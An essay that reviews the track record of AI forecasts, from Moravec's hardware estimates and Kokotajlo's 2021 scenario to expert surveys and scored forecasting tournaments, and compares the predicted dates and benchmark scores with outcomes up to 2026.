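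It is less clear that this explains why generative models arrived when they did. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ calculations, which would have taken a computer doing 10 trillion a second about 1,000 years. OpenAI trained it on a great many chips at once, which Moravec had thought unlikely. In 1998 he asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to produce one artificial human when "inexpensive original-model humans" were available. But he also wrote in the same article that a large central computer could do the training and the results could then be copied into any number of machines, which is a good answer to his question.

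Moravec was mostly wrong about the method. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he expected the fastest progress to come from robots that would repeat the evolution of animals, and he listed neural networks among the "well publicized fads" of the 1980s. By 1998 he had changed his mind about learning and expected programs to take most of their content from examples.

He was also wrong about the order in which abilities would arrive. In his 1991 timetable, robots would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals between 2000 and 2010, learn like small mammals in the 2010s, and reason like people only in the 2030s. Instead, computers learned to write essays and programs long before robots could clean an ordinary bathroom.

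In 1974 he had thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could supply enough computing power in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he estimated about 20 years, if people worked as hard on it as the weapons laboratories did on their own projects. Both forecasts depended on money that nobody offered, so they were not simply wrong. But the 1988 forecast was the best of several, so quoting it alone is selective.

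### Prediction, compression and understanding

Others foresaw the importance of prediction without naming a date. Shannon had noticed that a good predictor can shorten a text. If two people always make the same guesses, one can send only the corrections and the other can reconstruct the rest, so better guesses make the message shorter. The penalty used to train a language model is the number of bits that an ideal code based on its predictions would need to encode the text.

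In 1999 the computer scientist Matt Mahoney argued from this that compressing text is an AI problem, because the best possible compression requires everything a reader knows about language and the world. In 2006 the AI theorist Marcus Hutter offered a €50,000 prize for compressing 100 million characters of Wikipedia. Radford and colleagues later tested GPT-2 on the same file and found that the model needed 0.93 bits per character, compared with 0.99 for the previous best model on that benchmark.

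Mahoney and Hutter had therefore identified the right objective 20 and 13 years before GPT-2, respectively, but not large networks as the way to reach it. The prize rules discouraged large networks because entrants had to count the size of their program as part of the compressed file, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters takes up many times more space than the text.

### The bet on scale

A few researchers expected larger networks to keep improving, and some of them staked money on it. Alec Radford, Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever worked on both GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI paid to train GPT-3, which was more than 100 times the size of GPT-2, when nobody could be sure of the result. In a 2019 essay, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that over 70 years, general methods that exploit more computing power had repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. He did not predict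 which abilities more computing power would produce, or when.

There had also been hints in experiments. Radford and colleagues mention a 2018 model that was trained only to write Wikipedia articles but also learned to translate names between languages.

Some people foresaw that AI would be important but not which method would succeed. In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews attended a conference where many participants were already worried about advanced AI, and he criticised them for it in print. Matthews (2026) admits in *The AI people have been right a lot* that this was a mistake. But the transformer did not exist in 2015, and the participants were not predicting that a program for completing text would lead the field. Similarly, when Shane Legg helped found the AI company DeepMind in 2010, he expected AGI in the late 2020s, but the company first became famous for programs that played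 games.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

The most detailed successful forecast is "What 2026 Looks Like", an August 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation. He wrote it as a year-by-year story of 2022 to 2026 and did not expect every detail to come true.

Kokotajlo expected companies to turn text predictors into chatbots, and then have the chatbots write "notes to self" before answering. He expected "bureaucracies" to follow, in which several copies of a model divide up a task and check each other's work. Developers now call these techniques chain of thought and agents. He also expected AI assistants to become really useful in 2026, which they did. In an interview in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), he says he kept asking what the obvious next step would be and extended existing trends in model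 size. He adds that he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years".

A reader of the forum LessWrong graded the first three years in *evaluating what 2026 looks like so far* (2025).

| Year of the story | Claims | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

Just over half of the claims were right, and the share fell from 78 percent for 2022 to 44 percent for 2024. The grades are rough because one person assigned them in about an hour, mostly by intuition. The grader counted the prediction that hype would begin to fade in 2024 among the worst, but a commenter thought it was exactly right.

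The grader also scored each claim from 0 to 2 for correctness. Kokotajlo averaged 1.43. Isaac Asimov scored 0.82 in an earlier study that used the same scale, but he was predicting an average of 36 years ahead.

Kokotajlo expected a flood of AI propaganda and separate internets for different political and religious groups, but neither happened on the scale he described. He also wrongly expected new factories to end the chip shortage by 2024. Nardo (2026) re-examines the essay in *Forecasting alpha is running out* and finds that the technical forecasts held up, while most of the political and cultural ones did not.

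Kokotajlo correctly predicted that developers would produce agents, and when, but he was wrong about part of the method. He thought they would train language models on games, such as the strategy game Diplomacy. They mainly used mathematics, programming and web research instead.

### Foresight or luck?

If enough people make forecasts, some will be right by chance. Suppose that 100 people each make a different bold prediction with a 1 percent chance of coming true. The chance that at least one comes true is

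1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

and afterwards that person will look like a prophet. The failures are easy to forget. *2025 in AI predictions*, which collects forecasts from many people, includes one that AI would score 75 percent on a difficult test called Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025. The best score it reports is 37.2 percent. Matthews, who now trusts the people who took AI seriously early on, mentions an older group of futurists, the Extropians, whose forecasts went badly wrong.

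Luck is a less plausible explanation for Moravec's hardware forecast than for a single date, because the forecast rested on a long trend that continued for decades. He also stands out from only a small group, since few experts were still forecasting human-level AI in the 1980s. About 70 percent of the forecasts in the collection Muehlhauser examined came from the earliest AI scientists, from a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and from the people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

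Luck does not easily explain 19 correct claims in one essay, though several depended on the same trends and were likely to come true together. Enthusiasts also tend to judge forecasts generously. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo "got it all right" before listing exceptions, and its author, Scott Alexander, worked with Kokotajlo on his next scenario.

That scenario, *AI 2027*, is a better test of skill because Kokotajlo was already known when he and his colleagues published it in April 2025. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they rate their prediction that specialised coding agents would begin to transform programming as "fairly accurate". They were grading their own work, but Nardo also considers the technical forecasts roughly on track, though not the prediction that China would bring its AI laboratories together by mid-2026, which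 Nardo counts as wrong.

Some of the people who built generative models expected a good part of what happened, and Kokotajlo described chatbots and agents before most people had used either. But he was writing a year after GPT-3, when anyone could see what a large language model did. Earlier forecasters foresaw at most one or two parts of this development. Moravec predicted a date and Mahoney identified an objective, but neither predicted that a network trained to continue text would translate, write programs and answer questions by the early 2020s.

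## Which abilities came sooner or later than researchers forecast?

People remember Moravec and Kokotajlo partly because some of their forecasts came true. Measuring how well AI researchers in general foresee progress requires forecasts from many of them, collected before anyone knew the outcomes. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues have gathered such forecasts in four surveys. They asked people who had recently published at leading AI conferences when AI would be able to do dozens of tasks, from folding laundry to proving theorems.

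*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey answered by 352 of the 1,634 authors contacted, or about 21 percent. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) received 738 replies from about 4,271 people, or 17 percent. The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), contacted authors from six conferences and journals instead of two and offered $50 for taking part. It received 2,778 replies from 18,459 working addresses, or 15 percent. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 researchers answered the fourth survey, in December 2024.

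Most of the people invited did not reply, so the results could be skewed. In 2023 the team compared samples of respondents and nonrespondents and found no sign of a strong bias. However, industry workers were only 61 percent as common among respondents as among nonrespondents. This may matter because companies build most of the leading systems and their staff see them first.

Each person also answered only a few of the questions. In 2016 the forecast for each task came from between 24 and 52 people.

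### How the wording changed the answers

Survey respondents estimated when each task would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. A public demonstration therefore proves that a task is feasible, but the task may have been feasible long before. If no laboratory has tried a task, the lack of a demonstration is little evidence that it is infeasible.

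Half of the respondents were given probabilities, such as 50 percent, and asked how many years it would take for the task to become that likely. The other half were given dates, such as ten years ahead, and asked for the probability. The two versions are logically equivalent, but people given dates made later forecasts. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that, for the 2016 task of sorting pictures of unfamiliar objects into groups, one version implied an even chance by 2020 and the other by 2026. In 2023, the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence were 17 years in one version and 34 in the other.

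Grace's team fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averages the curves and finds the year when the average reaches 50 percent. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement.

These choices can affect whether the researchers look like good forecasters. Alexander, who used median answers, writes that the 2016 respondents expected AI to write good school essays in 2023, which he calls "exactly right". Grace and colleagues published a date of 2026. Alexander also credits the forecast to "this panel of 352 experts", but only 42 of them had answered the question.

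### Forecasts and outcomes

The 2016 dates in this table are the survey team's combined forecasts, and the 2022 dates are the median answers that Alexander lists. Because the methods differ, a gap of a year or two between the columns means little. Alexander graded most of the outcomes up to 2023.

| Task | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of the video game Angry Birds | 2019 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
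| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Beat the best players at the strategy game StarCraft 2, seeing only the screen | 2022 | 2025 | No known case |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothes-shop worker | 2022 | 2027 | No known case |
| Answer easily looked-up factual questions better than an expert | 2023 | 2026–27 | 2022 |
| Write simple Python programs, such as one that sorts a list | 2024 | 2025 | 2021 |
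| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy room as well as a person | 2024 | 2027 | 2022, disputed |
| Assemble any Lego set with a general-purpose robot | 2024 | 2027 | No known case |
| Write a school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Give good answers to questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Beat the best Go players after practising no more than they have | 2034 | 2032 | No known case |
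| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | 2027 | By 2026 |
| Routinely think up and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | 2037 | Partly, in 2026 |

The language and programming tasks came one to four years earlier than the 2016 forecasts, and mathematics came decades earlier. The laundry and Lego tasks are late, as are two of the video games. In 2023, the newsletter Planned Obsolescence reported much the same pattern, with language and programming ahead of the forecasts and games and robotics behind.

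Alexander judged the 2016 survey "just right" overall because he counted six milestones that came earlier than forecast and six that came later. But these errors cancel out only in an average, so someone who used the survey to decide whether to prepare first for automated writing or automated laundry would have chosen the wrong one.

The program AlphaGo had already beaten the champion Lee Sedol two months before the 2016 survey began, but the survey's Go question was about a harder task, winning after training on only as many games as a top player has played. The survey estimated that Lee had played about 50,000 games and AlphaGo 100 million against itself. AlphaGo's win had been a surprise. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs of the time, had guessed that such a win would take about ten years.

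### Who decides that AI has reached a milestone?

Alexander calls his grading "hard and subjective", and he had three judges for at least some of the milestones. All three agreed that the program Pluribus had met the poker milestone in 2019 by beating leading professionals, although it never entered the World Series of Poker.

Other grades are easier to dispute. Alexander's list for the 2016 survey dates speech transcription to 2022, but his list for the 2022 survey marks it as not yet achieved. A lenient judge might have counted the StarCraft milestone as met in 2019, when DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8 percent of players, although it received data directly from the game instead of watching the screen and did not reliably beat the best players.

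The 2022 respondents also seem to have disagreed with the judges about which milestones AI had met, or not to have known about the results. They expected AI to reach the poker milestone in 2027 and to write simple Python programs in 2025, although Alexander dates these to 2019 and 2021. Grace's team had kept the old questions even where AI had probably met the milestone already, and respondents may have assumed that the survey would include only unmet milestones.

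### Why the 2022 forecasts did worse

By the time Alexander graded the 2022 survey, AI had reached nine of its 32 milestones, all of them earlier than forecast. Any milestone reached by then would have been early, because none of the median forecast dates was before 2024, so the size of the errors is better evidence than their direction. Respondents had given less than a 10 percent chance that eight of the nine would arrive so soon. The judges decided that ChatGPT, released about four months after the survey closed, met five milestones that respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

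Respondents were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would learn the tasks. They expected Angry Birds to come first. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the predicted and actual orders, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds right for a task's difficulty, whatever the current date. If so, a task that seemed six years away in 2016 would still seem six years away in 2022. The typical forecast slipped by three years over that period, rather than the full six, so this habit is perhaps half of the explanation. It produced good forecasts in 2016 because many moderately hard tasks were about six years away.

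### Mathematics

The largest recent error concerned famous open problems in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. Respondents to the 2023 survey estimated when AI could take a list of such long-standing problems and "solve one without more input from humans", and their median answer was about 2054.

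OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem 21 months later, on 8 September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. OpenAI's computer-checked proof shows that it doesn't always, because the fluid's speed can become infinite at some point even when the only outside force on it is smooth. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026).

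*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, then proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November with the company's internal Claude models. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the points where a particular function equals zero, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

Only the first of these results comes close to the survey's strict wording, since Alpöge worked on the second alongside the models. Even the first is in some dispute, because the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster and Alpöge have since proved a version with no outside force, also with a lot of help from AI, as Terence Tao (November 2026) describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced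 Navier-Stokes singularity*. Still, forecasters who expected to wait until 2054 did not foresee AI contributing this much by 2026.

In October OpenAI also announced solutions to more than 100 other open problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the number theorist Tim Santens said he had thought one of the results was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognised a technique from his own papers in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Nine researchers, including the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers and Martin Hairer, formed an independent group, AGMAI, whose first task was to advise OpenAI on how to release so many results.

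The respondents expected to wait about 29 years and waited less than two, so their forecast was too long by a factor of about 17. By comparison, RAND's 1964 panel expected a machine with a high IQ score in 26 years, and it took about 60. However, a person who gives a median of 2054 might also see a 10 percent chance by 2030.

Some forecasters expected faster progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a Forecasting Research Institute report on a panel of 339 experts, gives a median probability of 60 percent that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one. Sarma and colleagues note that these experts disagreed widely, with a quarter of them saying at least 81 percent and another quarter 30 percent or less. According to Todd, few people predicted the breakthrough; Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt did so in July 2025, and the AI critic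 Gary Marcus dismissed his prediction as "pure fantasy". Todd had given the breakthrough a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Forecasts in earlier surveys had moved in the right direction. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecasts for the Putnam contest and for publishable theorems each moved more than 20 years earlier. Grace and colleagues found that the average forecast for theorems then barely changed between 2022 and 2023, despite ChatGPT's arrival, while forecasts for most tasks moved earlier.

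Researchers probably saw original mathematics as a different kind of work from answering questions. Todd expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad, where the answers are known, only 14 months before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that 20 years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have named AI solving Millennium problems as a sign that it was time to panic. They would have chosen it because it seemed so remote.

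The 2023 respondents also expected AI to be able to wire a new house before it solved a famous open problem. Asked to name one of the last occupations that machines would be able to take over fully, they most often chose computing and mathematical jobs, well ahead of healthcare. The forecast about occupations may still turn out to be right, because mathematicians do more than prove theorems.

### Self-driving cars

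The best-known forecasts about driving came from company leaders, who had a commercial interest in sounding confident.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012: ordinary people will be able to use self-driving cars within five years | Google's sister company Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 |
| Ford, 2016: driverless taxis without a steering wheel by 2021 | Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022 |
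| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2016: a car will drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not do this |
| Elon Musk, 2019: more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla began with a few cars in Austin in 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat |

Brin's forecast was about three years too early, a small error for this field. Musk's forecast for 2020 was much worse because it gave a number as well as a date, and Tesla still had far fewer than a million robotaxis five years later.

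In late 2026, people in parts of several American and Chinese cities can order a driverless taxi. Most of the world has no such service, and nearly all private cars still need a driver who is ready to take over. Whether the forecasts failed depends on what they are taken to have predicted. Cars can drive with no one at the wheel, as Brin expected, but only in areas that a company has mapped and tested, and they have not replaced ordinary driving.

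The researchers surveyed in 2016 were more cautious than the companies. They gave an even chance that machines would be able to do a truck driver's whole job better and more cheaply than a person by 2027. That date has not arrived, but it looks too early. In 2025 the company Aurora ran trucks between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel, then put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request. Researchers forecast a later date in the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

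Some abilities also came sooner than forecast. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of something that would be very hard to program. Within six years Google was testing cars that could do it, though the remaining work on self-driving cars took longer than enthusiasts expected.

### Household robots

Forecasts of robot servants have been failing for longer. RAND's panel expected them by 1990, and Moravec expected robots to clean bathrooms by 2010. The 2016 survey covered single chores instead, and its forecast for folding laundry was 2022, only six years ahead.

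The Japanese firm Seven Dreamers was already developing a cabinet that folded clothes, but the machine took several minutes to fold one T-shirt, and the company went bankrupt in 2019. In 2024 the American company Physical Intelligence showed a robot that took clothes out of a dryer and folded them. This was a big advance because the robot had learned the skill from examples and could handle a crumpled pile, but it was still much slower than a person.

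In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid household robot. When a *Wall Street Journal* reporter tried it, a person was controlling it remotely, and the robot took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. The company planned for remote operators to help with chores the robot had not yet learned. Robot vacuums and lawn mowers remain the only household robots that people buy in large numbers.

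The laundry task is therefore at least four years later than forecast, and the Lego task at least two. Both errors are small compared with the one in mathematics, and the 2022 respondents' date for both tasks, 2027, has not passed. But the researchers got the order badly wrong, because in 2016 they put the laundry task 28 years before the Putnam contest.

### Why did some abilities come first?

The supply of training data may explain why some abilities came sooner than forecast and others later. The internet contains a vast amount of writing and computer code, which fits the early progress on essays, factual questions and Python, while nobody had a similar collection of recorded hand movements. Go also supports this explanation, since a program that could play 100 million practice games beat the champion, while no program is known to have done so with the 50,000 a human could play. Driving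 fits less well, because self-driving cars came late even though carmakers have recorded billions of miles of driving.

Automatic checking may matter as much. A computer can check whether a program runs correctly, whether a mathematical answer is right and, if a proof is written in a formal language, whether each step follows. Developers can therefore let a model try millions of problems and reinforce whatever worked, without paying anyone to mark the results. This probably explains much of AI's rapid recent progress in mathematics. But automatic checking is not essential, because language models learned to write good essays although no computer could grade them reliably. It is not sufficient either, since Angry Birds displays a score after every shot and AI had still not beaten the best players by 2023, perhaps because few laboratories cared about the game.

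The cost of mistakes is a third difference. Suppose an AI agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a proof. If 10,000 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99995

and the failures cost only computing time. Now suppose a car has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious error on each trip. The chance that it completes 1,000 trips without one is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

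which no regulator would accept. The same level of reliability is excellent for finding proofs and useless for driving.

It also takes a long time to show that a car is safe enough. American drivers have about 1.25 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. Even if a driverless fleet had none at all, it would have to cover about

3 ÷ (1.25 ÷ 100,000,000) = 240 million miles

before one could be 95 percent confident that its rate was lower. (The 3 comes from the fact that an event expected three times has about a 5 percent chance of not happening at all.)

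This explanation fits driving well but not laundry, since folding a shirt badly is harmless. For household robots, the shortage of data and the difficulty of handling soft, irregular objects seem more important. Moravec's paradox, that skills people find easy can be the hardest to program, applies to both laundry and Lego, but it provides no timeline for either.

The pattern may come partly from how the questions were worded. The mathematics question required AI to solve only one problem from a list, while the robotics questions required it to assemble "any" Lego set or to match the speed and quality of an experienced worker. If the question had been when a robot would first fold one shirt, the answer would have been before 2016, because researchers in California had a robot folding towels in 2010.

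Explanations are easy to fit to known outcomes, so the 2016 forecasts for dates still to come offer a fairer test. Respondents expected AI to be able to write a bestselling novel by 2049 and to do a surgeon's job by 2053. If progress depends mainly on data and the harm mistakes can do, AI should be able to write the novel much earlier than forecast, and do the surgeon's job far more than four years after that.

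## How accurate are recent forecasts with dates and probabilities?

Grace's surveys did not reward researchers for accurate forecasts. Since 2019, other organisations have run contests and panels that score people on their forecasts of AI progress over the next few months or years, often with prizes for accuracy. Many of the questions are about scores on named benchmarks, which leaves less room for dispute over whether a forecast was right.

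### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Between 60 and 70 people made forecasts on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters according to the accuracy of their probabilities. The prize pool was $5,000 per benchmark.

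| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge of 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Classifying pictures altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best score on MATH was 6.9 percent when forecasters predicted it would reach 52 percent by June 2025. Steinhardt thought that forecast was aggressive, but AI systems came within two points of it three years early. The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the ranges the forecasters had considered 90 percent likely.

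The size of the MATH error was partly due to luck. Google announced Minerva, the model behind the result, on the day of the deadline. If Google had waited until July, the best score at the deadline would have been about 7 percent, and the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been slightly too high. But the forecast of 21 percent for the following June would then have been far too low.

The forecasters may also not have tried very hard, since the prize money came to about $80 per person for each benchmark, spread over four years. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter. However, Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score for 2026. The group gave about a one-in-four chance that the score would be above 50 percent even by then.

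Steinhardt next made his own forecasts for June 2023, and *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares them with other people's. The best MATH score was 69.6 percent, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a lower score a 41 percent chance. The best MMLU score was 86.4 percent, at his 66th percentile. The crowd on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's crowd again did badly on MMLU. When its median forecast was 72.5 percent, Steinhardt pointed out that combining the strengths of two existing models should give about 74 percent.

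Steinhardt had also published his reasons in advance, listing possible sources of improvement on MATH such as a larger model and better ways of getting it to reason in steps. Most of these improvements occurred, which makes it less likely that his two good forecasts were luck. His main omission was that companies usually train larger models on more data as well.

### The Metaculus tournament

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a larger set of questions from Metaculus, also with prizes. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Prieto (2023) analysed these 69 in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*.

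Prieto looked at where each true value fell within the crowd's forecast. If a crowd has no bias, the true value should be above its median forecast about half the time. Prieto found no bias across all 69 questions together, but the crowd erred in opposite directions on different topics. It underestimated AI systems' benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. It may also have overestimated growth in economic measures, such as the stock-market value of technology companies.

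Prieto is wary of concluding that AI improves on tests faster than it affects the world, because some of the other measures had little to do with AI. One was the combined power of the world's top 500 supercomputers, many of which mainly run scientific simulations. The number of papers that appear in six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before or very soon after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

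The crowd was not very accurate. Metaculus gives a forecast a score of zero if it spreads the probability evenly over all the allowed values, and higher scores are better. The crowd averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site, and about 30 percent of its forecasts were no better than an even spread. The questions may have been harder than usual, or fewer good forecasters may have answered them.

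Prieto found no strong evidence that the crowd did worse on questions looking about two years ahead than on those looking less than a year ahead. The number of forecasters, between 25 and 100 per question, made no clear difference either.

 

### The 2022 tournament and the Mathematical Olympiad

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a comparison between specialists and superforecasters. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants made and discussed forecasts in four stages. The institute rewarded them for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. They could revise their answers until 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared.

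By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of these concerned what AI systems could do, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
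| Gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The Brier scores for the Olympiad forecast are

superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.955

specialists: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.835

Both Brier scores are close to 1, the worst possible score. The specialists gave the event nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but their scores barely differ because the Brier score penalizes all small probabilities almost equally when the event happens. The logarithmic penalty that developers use to train language models separates the two groups more clearly, at 3.5 points for the specialists and 5.4 for the superforecasters.

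Superforecasters had started even lower. According to Steinhardt, they gave only a 5 percent chance in the first stage that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55 percent. They raised their forecasts after Minerva's result, but not enough. The specialists may have done better partly because more of them had heard about Minerva in time.

### Why simple rules did as well

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Neither group's individual forecasters beat the "no change" rule or a trend line, even though "no change" was completely wrong about the Olympiad.

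The rare events among the questions gave the "no change" rule an advantage. Suppose that a forecaster gives each of 30 unlikely events a 5 percent chance. If none happens, the forecaster averages 0.0025 and the "no change" rule gets a perfect zero. Yet even if 5 percent was exactly right for every event and the events were unrelated, the chance that none would happen is

0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21

so the rule can easily win by luck.

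On other questions, the participants expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the specialists' was $3.50. Machines removed about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the specialists 600,000.

The specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. This made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Their better record on AI may therefore reflect optimism about their own fields as well as knowledge of the subject.

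The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. There is weak evidence that the median beat the "no change" rule, but it did not beat the trend line. A median also cannot correct an error that most people share, and most participants underestimated AI.

### Forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast AI progress in 2025, and the research group Epoch AI analysed the results. Most of the 421 participants came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three-quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so as a group they expected much faster progress than most researchers did.

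The last column of the table concerns those participants who also gave a range that they considered 80 percent likely to contain the answer.

| Measure | Latest value at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Actual | Ranges containing the actual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
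| SWE-bench Verified: repairing real software | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| Cybench: problems from hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

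On average across the seven questions, about 77 percent of the ranges contained the actual value, close to the ideal 80 percent. But fewer than half of the participants gave a usable range, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

The almost perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly a coincidence. OpenAI announced a new model, o3, while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2 to 24 percent. The median forecast from before the announcement was about 30 percent too low, and the median from after it was about 10 percent too high. The testing procedure also changed, since OpenAI had measured the 24 percent itself, while the final figure came from Epoch AI, which measured only 18.7 percent for o3.

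Participants underestimated scores on Cybench for two main reasons, judging by the explanations a few dozen of them wrote. Some based their forecasts on how hard the problems were and ignored the trend in scores. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because skill at hacking would attract scrutiny.

The revenue forecast was worse. The survey's starting figure was out of date, since the three companies' annualised revenue was already about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. But many participants also expected revenue to double or triple in a year, when it grew by a factor of about 4.8. Even tripling from the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

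The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the risks from its models. The median participant gave a 60 percent chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65 percent for models acting autonomously, and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is

(0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49) / 3 ≈ 0.26

which is slightly worse than answering 50 percent each time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone by, but participants clearly underestimated how much models could help a non-expert with biology.

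People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than others did, but they were no more accurate. A person may expect high scores and still think human-level AI is decades away, because the tests leave out much of what people do at work.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began its panel in June 2025. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the panel surveys specialists and the general public every month and includes about 60 superforecasters.

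One question in the April and May 2026 survey was about time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. The evaluation group METR publishes time horizons for software tasks, and the longest at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted a horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. All three groups had expected the horizon to double in about eight months, but it doubled in less than three weeks. As with Minerva, a single release accounted for most of the predicted increase.

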